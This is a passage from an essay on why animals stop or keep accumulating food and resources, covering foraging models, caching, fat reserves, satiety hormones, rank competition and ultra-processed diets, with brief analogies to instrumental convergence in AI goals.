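This is the clearest case in the foraging literature of competing values limiting how much an agent takes. The kangaroo rat would gain by eating the extra seeds, but it leaves them because it also wants to stay alive. A forager with no predators to fear should go back and take more.

Nonacs built these trade-offs into a simulation. Each animal has an energy reserve between 0 and 50, burns one unit per time step and dies if it runs out. Each prey item provides five units. A predator may be hiding in the patch, but this becomes less likely the longer the animal has been there safely. Moving to a new patch is therefore dangerous. Nonacs worked backwards from the final time step to find the best decision for every combination of reserve, remaining food and danger, then simulated 20,000 animals that followed those decisions.

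Animals using the best strategies always stayed at least as long as the theorem predicts, and longer in at least some patches. In the standard conditions, animals that followed Charnov's rule had a survival score only 21% as high as that of animals using the best strategy. When Nonacs changed the conditions so that moving less often no longer made an animal safer, the figure rose to 98%. So the overstaying in his survey may be a sensible response to danger, although many of the experiments took place in laboratories and aviaries, where overstaying would have to be a habit the animals brought with them.

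He also varied the animals' goals. Those whose only aim was survival settled at a reserve of about 38 units out of 50. Those that competed for mates, where bigger animals did better, settled at about 42, and those feeding young kept only about 8. Energy was useful for all three goals, as expected from the instrumental convergence thesis, but the size of the reserve depended heavily on the goal. A low reserve doesn't mean the parents gathered little, since they were turning food into offspring. In all three cases the reserve was 15–25% lower than that of animals following Charnov's rule, because gathering more would have exposed them more to predators.

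Other modellers dispute this last result. They found that animals keep their reserves below the maximum only if being heavy is itself dangerous. Nonacs concedes that his figures depend on the maximum he chose. When he raised it from 50 to 60, the survivors' reserve rose from 38 to 46. But he argues that the important figure is the reserve as a proportion of the maximum, which stayed at roughly three quarters.

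### Enough food, or as much as possible

A forager that follows Charnov's rule maximises its rate of intake. It leaves each patch to gather more, and the theorem includes no condition under which it would stop foraging altogether. With 9 minutes of travel, it collects 240 units an hour for as long as it continues.

The ecologist Thomas Schoener distinguished energy maximisers from time minimisers. An energy maximiser does best by getting as much food as it can in the time available. A time minimiser does best by getting a fixed amount of food as quickly as possible, so that it can do something else or hide. If a time minimiser that needs 240 units a day and an energy maximiser with two hours to forage both live in the 9-minute habitat, both want the highest possible rate, so both should spend 6 minutes in each patch and leave 40 units behind. The time minimiser goes home after an hour with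 its 240 units, while the energy maximiser forages for the second hour and collects 480 in total.

If the food in every patch doubles, both animals still spend 6 minutes in each one. But the time minimiser now finishes in half an hour with the same 240 units, while the energy maximiser forages for its full two hours and collects 960. Their behavior in any one patch is identical, so an observer couldn't tell which kind of animal it was even if its behavior fit the marginal value theorem perfectly. Calling an animal a time minimiser also doesn't explain why its need stops at 240 units, which would take a separate account of satiation.

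The design of the experiments makes contentment even harder to see. Cowie's great tits had gone without food beforehand, the pigeons were underweight, and the players in the orchard game earned money for every apple and could leave a tree only to look for another. An animal that isn't trying to eat can't be used to test a theory of efficient eating, so the researchers chose or made subjects that wanted more. To find out whether an animal ever has enough, an observer has to let it feed freely and measure how much it takes over a day or a season, including what it carries off and stores.

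## Food stores: how much animals put by

A jay that buries a nut in September uses time and energy but gets no benefit until it digs the nut up. This makes stored food the clearest animal case of instrumental accumulation. Ecologists call storing food hoarding or caching, and they call each hidden portion a cache. Hoarding has evolved repeatedly in both vertebrates and invertebrates, as Daw, Beheim and Wascher (2025) note in *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids*, so birds and bees probably didn't inherit it from a common ancestor. A cache can grow much larger than a reserve of body fat because the animal doesn't have to carry it.

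### Who eats the store

The ecologists Malte Andersson and John Krebs concluded in 1978 that hoarding evolves only if the hoarder recovers more of its store than other animals do. Hoarding benefits the hoarder less when others recover the food, as Careau (2007) summarises their point.

Suppose one bird in a flock of five hides 100 nuts, and hiding each nut uses as much energy as 0.15 of a nut provides. If all five birds are equally good at finding the nuts, each gets 20. The hoarder used the energy of 15 nuts to hide them, so it gains only 5, while the other four gain 20 each. Every bird benefits, but those that hid nothing benefit most, so over the generations they would replace the hoarders. If the hoarder instead finds 40 nuts and the others find 15 each, the hoarder gains 25 and hoarding can spread. In general, the hoarder gains more than each of the others when r − c > s, where r is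 the share of the store it recovers, c is the energy used to hide an item as a fraction of the energy the item provides, and s is the share that each of the others gets.

Memory can provide this advantage. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, a 2025 paper on the tit family, describes an experiment in which Sherry and colleagues let marsh tits hide sunflower seeds with one eye covered. In small songbirds, each eye sends its signals to the opposite half of the brain. Birds found their seeds as well as usual when the same eye was covered during the search, but did no better than a random search when the cover was moved to the other eye. A thief that had not watched the seeds being hidden would presumably do no better.

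But Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, found that hoarding could spread in a flock without memory or any other special means of retrieval. A bird might, for example, find more of its own caches simply because it feeds where it hid them. Either way, the hoarder needs some private benefit. Without one, hoarding may disappear even if every member of the flock would be better off with larger stores.

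### How many caches to make

An animal that benefits from hoarding still has to stop at some point. In a simple model, an animal faces a shortage that could last any number of days from 0 to 100, all equally likely. It needs one item of food a day during the shortage, and leftover food is worthless. Each cache holds one item, and making it uses up the equivalent of 0.15 of an item. The animal recovers a share r of its caches.

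After n caches, the animal can expect to recover rn items, enough for rn days. One more cache adds r items on average, but these matter only if the shortage lasts longer than rn days, which has a probability of 1 − rn/100. The animal should therefore stop where

r(1 − rn/100) = c

Rearranging gives n = (100/r)(1 − c/r). With c = 0.15, the best number of caches is:

| Share recovered (r) | Caches made | Items recovered | Chance that the shortage outlasts the store |
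|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 85 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 125 | 75 | 25% |
| 0.3 | about 167 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 125 | 25 | 75% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The animal stores more when theft losses are moderate, but stores less or stops when they are heavy. Theft makes caching less worthwhile because each cache yields less, but it also means the animal needs more caches to cover a shortage of any given length. This second effect is larger until the share recovered falls to 0.3, twice what the animal uses to make a cache. Below that, caching declines steeply, and it stops when a cache returns no more than the animal used to make it.

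The average shortage lasts 50 days, so an animal that recovers 60% of its caches stores two and a half times as much food as it will need on average. It will still run out one time in four, even though an observer might call the store greedy. The animal with the largest store runs out half the time.

This animal would stop even if c, the cost of making a cache, were zero. With r at 0.6, it would make 167 caches, enough for the longest possible shortage of 100 days, and a further cache would be useless. Suppose instead that shortages still average 50 days but have no upper limit, with the chance of one longer than x days falling as e^(−x/50). With c at 0.15, the animal would make about 116 caches, close to the 125 it makes when shortages have a limit, so it would be hard to tell the two animals apart by watching them at ordinary values of c. If c were zero, however, the animal without a limit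 would never stop, because every extra cache would make it a little safer, just as Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

### Nutcrackers and their surplus

Clark's nutcracker, a mountain bird of western North America related to crows and jays, stores far more pine seeds in late summer and autumn than it seems to need. *How Nutcrackers Find Their Seed Stores* (Tomback, 1980) cites Vander Wall and Balda's (1977) estimate that one bird in northern Arizona may store 22,000 to 33,000 piñon pine seeds in a season, containing 2.2 to 3.3 times the energy it requires. Tomback's own estimate for the Sierra Nevada was as many as 32,000 whitebark pine seeds, up to three times what one bird requires for spring and summer. In 1982 she estimated that birds store three to five times what they require.

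In *Foraging of Clark's Nutcrackers on Rapidly Changing Pine Seed Resources*, Vander Wall (1988) estimated wild nutcrackers' total seed stores from how long the birds took to fill the pouch under the tongue, fly to a storage site and bury the seeds. He assumed that they spent half of each day collecting. By this estimate, each bird in his Utah study area stored 97,700 kilojoules of energy in 1978 and 141,400 in 1980. A bird needs about 49,500 kilojoules to survive from mid-October to mid-April. After allowing for incomplete digestion, the stores were 1.8 and 2.6 times that requirement.

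Theft may explain much of the surplus. Tomback buried 20 artificial caches in March, and when she dug them up three months later, rodents had completely emptied 17. She suggested that nutcrackers store several times what they need because they will lose so many caches. At a loss of 85%, though, the animal in the model would not cache at all, so nutcrackers must lose fewer caches, put less effort into each one, or, as seems likely, both. Tomback thought that fewer caches would have been emptied by April and May, and that deep snow may protect others from rodents. Vander Wall's figures also suggest that storing takes little effort at the height of the piñon harvest. A bird needed about 25 minutes to fill its pouch, make the round trip and bury 30 seeds, which held about four fifths of the energy it would need for a winter day. If c were 0.05 instead of 0.15, the model's animal would make 444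 caches even if it recovered only 15% of them.

Besides eating stored seeds to survive the winter, nutcrackers feed them to their nestlings and, through the summer, to young that have left the nest, Vander Wall notes. A store three times as large as one adult's requirement is less excessive if several young birds will eat from it. But the importance of stored seeds in the breeding season seems to vary. *Clark's Nutcracker Breeding Season Space Use and Foraging Behavior*, a study of radio-tagged birds, recorded seeds from caches in only 1% of feeding observations in 2011 and 9% in 2012. The food was unidentified in more than a third of each year's observations, so the true shares may be higher.

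None of this shows that a nutcracker stops storing when it has enough. In Vander Wall's study, the birds made up to 13 trips a day in late September and early October, then fewer and fewer as they and other animals emptied the cones. They stopped because the seeds ran out. In 1980, when the piñon crop was large, each bird stored about 45% more energy than in 1978. The simpler explanation is that the birds took what they could get, though they may have wanted a larger store that year. To find out whether they would have kept storing, someone would have to provide extra seeds late in the season.

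Nutcrackers store less than they could so that they can eat what they store. Most of the birds Vander Wall watched carried their seeds one to five kilometres, although burying them beneath the trees would have saved time and let them store more. He suspects that rodents would rob more of the caches near the trees. If so, the birds' behavior serves how much food they will have later, not just how much they store.

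### Woodpeckers and chickadees

Acorn woodpeckers keep their food in one place, where it is easier to defend than in thousands of scattered caches. They drill holes in trees and wedge an acorn into each, creating what ornithologists call a granary. The birds live in groups, and breeders of the same sex within a group are typically close relatives, according to *Lifetime reproductive benefits of cooperative polygamy vary for males and females*. This changes Andersson and Krebs's calculation, because an acorn eaten by a sister, who carries many of the same genes, isn't a complete loss to the bird that stored it. The number of holes limits how many acorns the birds can store, but they can drill more, so their storage space depends partly on earlier drilling.

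Climate should matter too, because the best number of caches in the model doubles when the longest possible shortage doubles from 100 to 200 days. Pravosudov and Clayton (2002) compared black-capped chickadees from Alaska with others from Colorado, where winters are milder. Under the same laboratory conditions, the Alaskan birds cached more and found their caches more efficiently. According to *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, species may differ in body form and other ways that affect their performance on memory tests. Comparing populations of one species avoids this problem.

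The chickadees had grown up in the wild, so the difference could have come from early experience as well as inheritance. Willow tits, European relatives of the chickadee, also hoard more when conditions get worse, so at least some hoarders adjust within their own lifetimes. In both cases the animals store more where food is more valuable. This difference is in the right direction, but the animals could still be storing too much or too little.

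### Does the animal plan?

An animal could build up a useful store without understanding what it is for. Natural selection may have given it an urge to hide food as an end in itself. The store would then help the animal survive and reproduce, but it would not strictly be an instrumental goal of the animal. Scrub-jays seem to have such an urge. They hide stones when they have no suitable food, and they keep caching even when they never get to recover anything, according to *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays*. In that paper's experiments, the birds showed no preference between trays they would get back after an hour and trays they would get back after two days.

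Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007) describes an experiment by Raby and colleagues (2007) that tested whether eight western scrub-jays could plan ahead. Each jay spent alternate mornings in a compartment where it got breakfast and in another where it got none. After six days, the jays were unexpectedly allowed to hide food in both compartments in the evening, and they hid more in the one where they had gone hungry. In a second experiment, each compartment had offered a different food for breakfast, and the jays tended to hide in each compartment the food it had not offered.

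These jays had no chance to cache in the compartments before the test, so their choices can't be explained by learning from earlier caching, which would not require foresight. An alternative from the psychologist Sara Shettleworth is harder to dismiss. The jays may simply have tended to hide food where they had not found that kind of food before. Spreading each food widely protects it from a thief that raids only one place, so natural selection could have favoured the habit even if jays don't plan ahead.

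Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, tested the two explanations against each other. Over nine days, each jay visited three compartments in rotation, while the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. For example, a compartment with peanuts on days 1 and 7 and macadamias on day 4 would have macadamias again on day 10 if the pattern continued. A jay that worked this out should hide peanuts there, while one that merely evened out the foods should hide macadamias, because it had found them there less often.

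The jays instead spread their caches without regard to compartment, and seemed to choose food by individual taste. In a statistical comparison of 13 models, the model describing this behavior received a probability of 0.997, against 0.0014 for the best version of the planning hypothesis and 0.00001 for the evening-out hypothesis. But the data were thin, since one of the six birds tested hid nothing and another hid only one item. A simpler follow-up, in which the compartments offered either food or no food, gave a similar result. This leaves the scrub-jay experiment without much support, but doesn't overturn it, because the species was different and the pattern harder to learn. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that Canada jays also failed to repeat the scrub-jays' performance.

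Other experiments tested whether jays store food they don't currently want. Researchers fed the birds one food until they lost interest in it, then let them cache. According to Amodio and colleagues, the jays preferred to cache a food that would be unavailable later, even when they had just eaten their fill of it. This suggests that losing appetite for a food need not stop an animal from accumulating it. But the jays had cached and recovered food several times during these studies, so they could have learned which choices were rewarded. Suddendorf and Corballis, whose criticism appears in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, also deny that scrub-jays preferred to store food that would become more desirable later.

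All these experiments test where or what a jay hides, not how much. A jay might understand that it will be hungry in one compartment tomorrow without knowing how many nuts would be enough. A researcher could test whether jays judge the amount they need by varying how long the coming shortage will last and seeing whether they stop caching sooner before a short one.

### Honeybees and empty comb

A well-calibrated hoarder should store more when it expects to need more, but not merely because it has more space than it needs. Honeybees fail this test. Rinderer and Baxter moved caged bees from cages with large or small amounts of empty comb into cages with the same amount, more, or less. The bees hoarded more when they had more empty comb, even though the extra comb did not increase their need for food. Bees moved from a little comb to a lot hoarded significantly more than bees in the comparison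 group.

The rule may still work well in nature. A wild colony builds its comb in a cavity, such as a hollow tree, that limits how much honey the colony can store. Empty comb there usually means that the store is low, so it makes sense to fill it. In the experiment, empty comb need not indicate a shortage, because a cage can contain plenty of it even when the bees have enough food.

A honey bee colony also has to divide its food between honey stores and other uses, such as raising males. Seeley (2002), in *The effect of drone comb on a honey bee colony's production of honey*, gave five colonies a natural amount of drone comb, which has larger cells for raising males, and gave another five none. From mid-May to late August, the colonies without drone comb gained an average of 48.8 kilograms, almost twice the 25.2 kilograms gained by those with it. The colonies without drone comb apparently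 stored as honey the food they would have used to raise males. The samples were small, and the gains varied widely.

How much food a bee colony stores depends on how much space it has and what else it can do with the food, as well as on how much it will need. A colony in a hollow tree eventually fills the cavity, but if a beekeeper keeps adding boxes of empty comb to a hive, the bees will keep filling them while the flowers last.

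## Why natural selection produced satiation

Explaining why many animals stop where honeybees keep storing requires distinguishing a resource's fitness value from an animal's want for it. The fitness value is how much one more unit adds to the number of descendants the animal can expect to leave. The want is whatever inside the animal makes it work for that unit. Animals don't calculate fitness values, but natural selection favoured those whose wants happened to follow fitness value in the conditions where they lived. Wants therefore usually match fitness value, but the two can differ when conditions change.

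An animal that lost interest in food while food was still valuable, or kept eating after extra food had become harmful, would leave fewer descendants. Satiation should therefore evolve where getting more of something eventually stops improving fitness or starts to reduce it.

### What another seed is worth

Charnov's theorem does not include the forager's hunger. In the 1980s, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, and separately Marc Mangel and Colin Clark, introduced models that do. In these state-dependent models, the best action depends on the animal's current state, usually its energy reserves, and on how much time is left. Modellers, including Nonacs, solve them with dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the end of the period.

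Suppose a small bird needs 3 units of reserves at dusk to survive the night. In each remaining hour of daylight it can forage, with a 50% chance of finding one unit and a 1% chance that a hawk kills it, or it can hide, which is safe but brings no food. (The example ignores the energy it burns during the day.) With one hour left, a bird with 3 units should hide, because it is then certain to survive. A bird with 2 units should forage, which gives it a 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 chance of surviving. A bird with 1 unit will die whatever it does.

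With two hours left, a bird with 2 units should forage. If it finds food it can hide for the last hour, and if it finds nothing it can try again, so its chance of survival is 0.99 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.495), or about 0.74. The same reasoning gives the other values:

| Units held with two hours left | Best action | Chance of surviving the night | Increase from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None helps | 0 | 0.245 |
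| 1 | Forage | 0.245 | 0.495 |
| 2 | Forage | 0.740 | 0.260 |
| 3 | Hide | 1 | 0 |

Depending on how much food a bird already has, one more seed can raise its chance of survival by almost 50 percentage points or not at all. This benefit rises and then falls as the bird's food supply grows, because a bird with nothing needs several lucky finds to survive. A bird that wanted food only as much as it improved survival would stop wanting more at 3 units.

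Real birds have to survive many nights, so a unit of energy they don't need tonight may keep them alive next week. *The policy which maximises long-term survival of an animal* (McNamara, 1990) models this longer problem. The animal constantly burns energy, finds food at random and can store only a limited amount. It dies if its reserves reach zero or a predator catches it.

Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, solved a similar model and found that the animal should forage when its reserves are at or below a threshold and rest when they are above it. If moving between the feeding place and the refuge carries extra danger, the animal should have two thresholds. It starts to feed at the lower one and stops at the upper one, which produces separate bouts of feeding and rest.

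### Starvation against predation

Animals have reason to stop eating largely because fat can be dangerous to gain and carry. A heavy bird manoeuvres less well when a hawk attacks, and it has to spend time in the open to put the weight on. Lima (1986), in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, therefore treated a wintering bird's body mass as a trade-off between the risks of starvation and predation.

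Let x be the grams of fat that a bird carries. Suppose that its risk of starving over the winter is e^(−2x) and its risk of being caught by a predator is 0.05x. These numbers are illustrative, but the shape of the starvation curve has a good justification. As Higginson and colleagues explain, the time an animal can last without food is proportional to its reserves, and the chance of finding nothing for that long falls steeply as the time increases. When both risks are small, the total risk of death is roughly their sum:

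e^(−2x) + 0.05x

The total is lowest where one more gram would reduce the risk of starvation by exactly as much as it would increase the risk of predation:

2e^(−2x) = 0.05

This gives x = ln(40)/2, or about 1.8 grams.

| Fat carried | Risk of starvation | Risk of predation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 g | 18.5% | 4.2% | 22.7% |
| 1.8 g | 2.5% | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| 2.8 g | 0.3% | 14.2% | 14.6% |

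(The table uses the unrounded optimum of 1.84 grams, and one gram either side of it.)

At the best weight, predators kill almost four times as many birds as hunger does. Higginson and colleagues also found that starvation was much rarer than predation in every case they examined. Few birds starve because most carry enough fat to prevent it, so the low number of starvation deaths doesn't mean that hunger is unimportant.

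Making fat less dangerous raises the best reserve only slowly. If the risk from predators halves to 0.025 per gram, the best reserve rises by 0.35 grams to ln(80)/2, or about 2.2 grams. Each further halving adds the same amount. For 5 grams to be the best reserve, the risk per gram would have to be about 550 times lower than in the original example. If the risk were zero, each extra gram would still make starvation slightly less likely, so the bird should carry as much as it physically can.

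In this example, more fat is always useful, but the bird should stop eating when the danger of carrying more outweighs the benefit. Over many generations, selection can build that limit into what the bird wants, and its appetite may then fade even where there are no hawks. A bird that turns down free food in a safe aviary is satiated, although its ancestors evolved to stop because extra fat was dangerous.

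The table also shows that being one gram too light raises a bird's risk of death by 11 percentage points, compared with only about 3 for being one gram too heavy. Higginson and colleagues found a similar asymmetry under all the conditions they tried, including famines and a predation risk that rises steeply with weight. They conclude that selection against storing too much fat is usually weak. We should therefore expect animals to have a stopping point, but not a very strict one.

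### Great tits and sparrowhawks

Pesticides provided an accidental test of the predation side of the trade-off. Organochlorine poisoning severely reduced Britain's sparrowhawk population in the 1960s, and the population recovered after authorities regulated the chemicals. *Predation risk and the cost of being fat* (Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, 1995) linked the changing number of hawks to changes in the body mass of British great tits since 1950, using body mass as a rough measure of fat.

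Individual tits also adjusted their own mass, so the average did not fall only because hawks ate the heaviest birds. The tits became lighter in particular regions as hawks recovered there, which makes a single nationwide cause, such as milder winters, less likely.

A much larger dataset suggests a smaller role for predators. *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland* (Furness and Robinson, 2018) analysed more than 900,000 captures of blue tits, coal tits and great tits between 1965 and 2017. The winter weight of all three species fell over that period. Great tits lost about 0.019 grams a year in midwinter, or about 1 gram out of 18 or 19 over the whole period, although part of this apparent loss arose because people caught the birds earlier in the day in later years.

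Furness and Robinson compared the effects of hawks and temperature on birds' weight, using a common scale. Birds were lighter when hawks were more numerous, but this effect was only about one twenty-fourth as large as that of warmer weather. Hawks had a larger effect in warm winters, which fits the theory, since a bird can lose fat most safely when it is least likely to starve.

These results don't refute Gosler and colleagues. The hawk figures begin only in December 1974 and are averages for all of England, whereas a tit responds to the hawks nearby. The birds also became lighter from year to year in a way that neither hawks nor temperature explained. Since hawk numbers rose for much of the period, this yearly trend may include part of their effect. Furness and Robinson suggest that more people feeding garden birds could also have contributed. Mild winters and garden feeders both make starvation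 less likely, so under the trade-off birds should carry less fat, even though food has become easier to get.

Experiments on predation have given mixed results. *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk* reports that wild great tits put off gaining weight until later in the day when researchers showed them model sparrowhawks. This shortens the time they spend flying heavy. But Broggi and Nilsson (2023), in *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, found no change in mass when they frightened 56 captive great tits with stuffed predators, alarm calls and chases for about a week. The birds also kept their mass when the researchers halved their food and made it less predictable, but they used about 7% less energy at rest. Broggi and Nilsson suggest that different kinds of predator may call for opposite responses, which could have cancelled out.

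The clearest evidence that birds store less than they could comes from starlings. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) reviews four experiments in which starlings had unlimited food for a week before researchers made access to it unpredictable. In three, the researchers removed the food for 20-minute periods chosen at random, and in the fourth, pecking a key no longer always produced food. Within a week the birds weighed about 3% more, although they were eating about 13% less. Bateson and Pepper infer that the starlings used less energy.

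A starling with unlimited food could therefore have been heavier, because it gained weight when food became harder to get. Its earlier weight was not limited by the food supply or by its ability to store fat. This is close to the free-resource test for satiation, and it shows that the stopping point changes with the bird's circumstances. When researchers unpredictably cut another group's feeding time by 40%, the starlings lost weight, presumably because they could no longer get enough food. Zebra finches have shown no weight gain when their food was unpredictable, so not every species responds as starlings do.

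### How the body signals enough

An animal needs a way to detect its reserves. During a meal, a stretched stomach and hormones from the gut signal fullness before the body has absorbed most of the food. Other signals track reserves over longer periods. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, so a fatter animal generally has more of it in its blood. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes how these signals reach the brain's reward system. Leptin and insulin reduce both feeding and the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Ghrelin, a hormone associated with hunger, increases both.

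Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates reward from the body's needs. Each regulated quantity, such as blood sugar or temperature, has an ideal level, called a set point. The animal's overall "drive" measures how far its body is from all of its set points together:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of one quantity and h₁* is its set point, and n and m determine how quickly drive grows with distance. The reward from eating or drinking something is the amount by which it reduces drive:

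r = D(before) − D(after)

With a single quantity, and with n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose an animal starts 10 units below its set point and each meal provides 4 units. The first meal takes it to 6 units below, which reduces drive from 100 to 36, a reward of 64. The second meal has a reward of 32. The third takes the animal from 2 units below the set point to 2 above, so its reward is zero, and a fourth would have a reward of −32. Another meal therefore eventually becomes something to avoid, whereas ordinary diminishing returns would only make each meal less rewarding than the last.

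Under the formula, a severe need also reduces the reward from meeting an unrelated one when n > m > 1. This matches the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behavior.

An animal with this kind of reward can maximize it and still stop eating. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if the animal gives less weight to future rewards than to present ones, the behavior that brings the most reward also keeps its body closest to the set point over time. Without this discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so a month of near-starvation would score as well as a month of comfort if both ended in the same state.

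Keramati and Gutkin illustrate their model's account of reward with an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or straight into the stomach through a tube. Animals that received water by mouth pecked the yellow key eagerly until they had drunk enough. Those that received it in the stomach never pecked it eagerly, although the water met the same need. Taste made the animals want the water, but in related tests the total amount they received, by either route, determined when they stopped. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate what food or drink will do for the body, which would explain why animals seek saccharin even though it has no calories.

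The model's symmetry is questionable because, in its basic form, being 2 units above the set point is as bad as being 2 units below, whereas in the winter example too little fat is far more dangerous than too much. Higginson and colleagues note that a lot of evidence conflicts with a simple set point for body fat, and they expect any set point to vary with conditions, as the starlings' weight did. Keramati and Gutkin list the idea that too large a reward becomes unpleasant as a prediction to be tested.

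Even if the model is right about eating, a set point for the body puts no direct limit on what an animal stores outside it. The model's agents learn to act before a need arises, much as some animals learn to warm up when a cue signals an injection that will lower their body temperature. Jays that have eaten their fill of a food will still cache it. A satisfied animal may have good reason to keep accumulating to stay satisfied, which also matters for proposals to give AI systems homeostatic goals.

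### When the payoff depends on rank

A bird with enough fat to survive the winter doesn't become less safe because its neighbour is fatter. In contests for mates, however, success depends on how a male compares with his rivals, and the returns to growing can increase as he approaches the top. Suppose that ten males picked at random compete and the largest fathers all the offspring. A male larger than half the population has a 0.2% chance of being larger than all nine rivals (0.5⁹), and growing until he is larger than 60% raises his chance to only 1%. If he is already larger than 90%, growing until he is larger than everyone raises his chance from 39% to 100%.

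A male competing with rivals on size and strength benefits from growing until he has passed them all, and benefits again if one catches up. The size he needs depends on how large the others have become, so selection would not favour a desire to grow that faded at a particular size or strength.

The harms of accumulation still limit it when animals compete, but the limit depends more on how large the harms are. Suppose that winning is worth 10 offspring and each extra kilogram reduces a male's offspring by 0.05 through added danger and delay. Growing by up to 200 kilograms could then be worthwhile to win, or up to 400 if the harm per kilogram halves. In the winter example, halving the harm from fat raised the best reserve by less than a fifth. In Nonacs's simulation, animals competing for mates kept larger reserves, but predators still made it worthwhile to stop short of the maximum.

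Elephant seals come close to the example of the ten males. Bulls fight for access to females on the breeding beaches, a small minority father most of the pups, and adult males weigh several times as much as females. Zador and LeCun's contrast between female elephants and the males that fight over mates fits the same pattern. Both sexes are intelligent, so intelligence alone can't explain the difference, but the reproductive gain from winning fights can. Human despots with large harems may be an extreme example of the same incentive at work.

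This evidence is weaker than the evidence on food. A bull's size shows that larger bulls reproduced more over many generations, but it doesn't show that he wants rank without limit. Researchers also can't offer animals unlimited rank, as they offered starlings unlimited food, because one animal can rise only if another falls. An animal that keeps fighting might be insatiable, or it might be defending a position that others want to take.

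The argument from selection still supports the limited claim that animals tend to stop wanting more of a resource if having more would have brought their ancestors little benefit or some harm. They need not stop if the benefit depended on having more than others. Satiation is not a general property of living agents, and the same animal can have some wants that fade and others that don't. During the breeding season, for example, a bull elephant seal goes without food for weeks while he fights for his place on the beach.

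## When satiation fails: abundance and exaggerated stimuli

Appetite follows cues such as sweetness and a stretched stomach. If conditions change so that these cues no longer match the animal's needs, its appetite may fade too late or not at all, much as the bees kept filling extra comb with honey.

### Gull chicks and a striped red rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. A newly hatched chick pecks at the spot, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a parent's bill. A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object, like this rod, that triggers a response more strongly than the natural one does.

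Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the preference came from the angle at which a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this idea on chicks of a related species. She varied the thickness of the rod and the number and width of its stripes, removed its features one at a time, and separately offered the chicks plain and striped food. She found little support for the viewing-angle explanation and some evidence that the rod appeals to the chicks' inborn taste in food, since they also chose food that was thin, red or striped. But she couldn't rule out that the preference is a useless by-product of how their nervous system works.

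Tinbergen's evidence about the color of the spot is less clear than textbooks suggest. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated his experiment on herring gull chicks. According to a news story copied on the photo blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, the chicks pecked more at black spots than red ones under Tinbergen's original procedure, which had not shown every color equally often. When every color appeared equally often, the chicks preferred red. Ross-Smith found that chicks quickly change what they peck at with experience, so uneven exposure could easily distort such a test.

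Exaggerating a cue can strengthen or weaken the response. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged the red spot on one member of yellow-legged gull pairs, and the partners doubled their feeding effort. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports the opposite effect in barn swallows. Researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to the parents, expecting them to bring more food, but the males brought less.

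### Free food on a hospital ward

The gull experiments test what starts a behavior. To learn whether modern food also interferes with stopping a meal, researchers have to let people eat freely and weigh the leftovers.

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, studied 20 adults living on a research ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, which manufacturers make largely from extracted ingredients and additives, and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order. The researchers matched the meals served on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt. They provided about twice as much food as each person needed and told people to eat as much or as little as they liked.

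People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms during their two weeks on it and lost 0.9 kilograms during their two weeks on the other diet. Yet they rated the two diets about equally pleasant and reported similar hunger and fullness on both, so they needed more calories on the ultra-processed diet to feel equally full.

People on the ultra-processed diet still left about 45% of the free food. The ward offered an average of about 5,400 calories a day, and they ate about 3,000. Their daily intake also fell by about 26 calories with each day on that diet, but two weeks was too short to tell where it would have settled.

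A longer trial found a smaller effect. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) supplied 55 overweight or obese adults in England with two diets for eight weeks each. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating, and participants could again eat as much as they wanted. They lost 2.1% of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.1% on ultra-processed food. Before the trial, they got about two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food and mostly did not follow the official advice.

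The true difference between the diets may be larger. People given the minimally processed diet second followed it less closely than those given it first, and the gap was 1.9 percentage points when only the first eight weeks were compared. Still, ultra-processed food did not make people gain weight when its overall nutritional content was good, so processing alone does not prevent satiation.

### Protein, variety and bulk

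One explanation for the excess in Hall's trial is the protein leverage hypothesis, that people keep eating until they have had enough protein. Someone who needs 300 calories of protein a day will stop at 2,000 calories if protein provides 15% of the calories in her food, but at 2,500 if it provides only 12%. Hall's participants did eat almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, and the ultra-processed food on offer contained slightly less of it. But Hall and colleagues calculated that protein leverage could explain at most about half of the excess. They also point out that the participants could instead have picked the foods with more protein.

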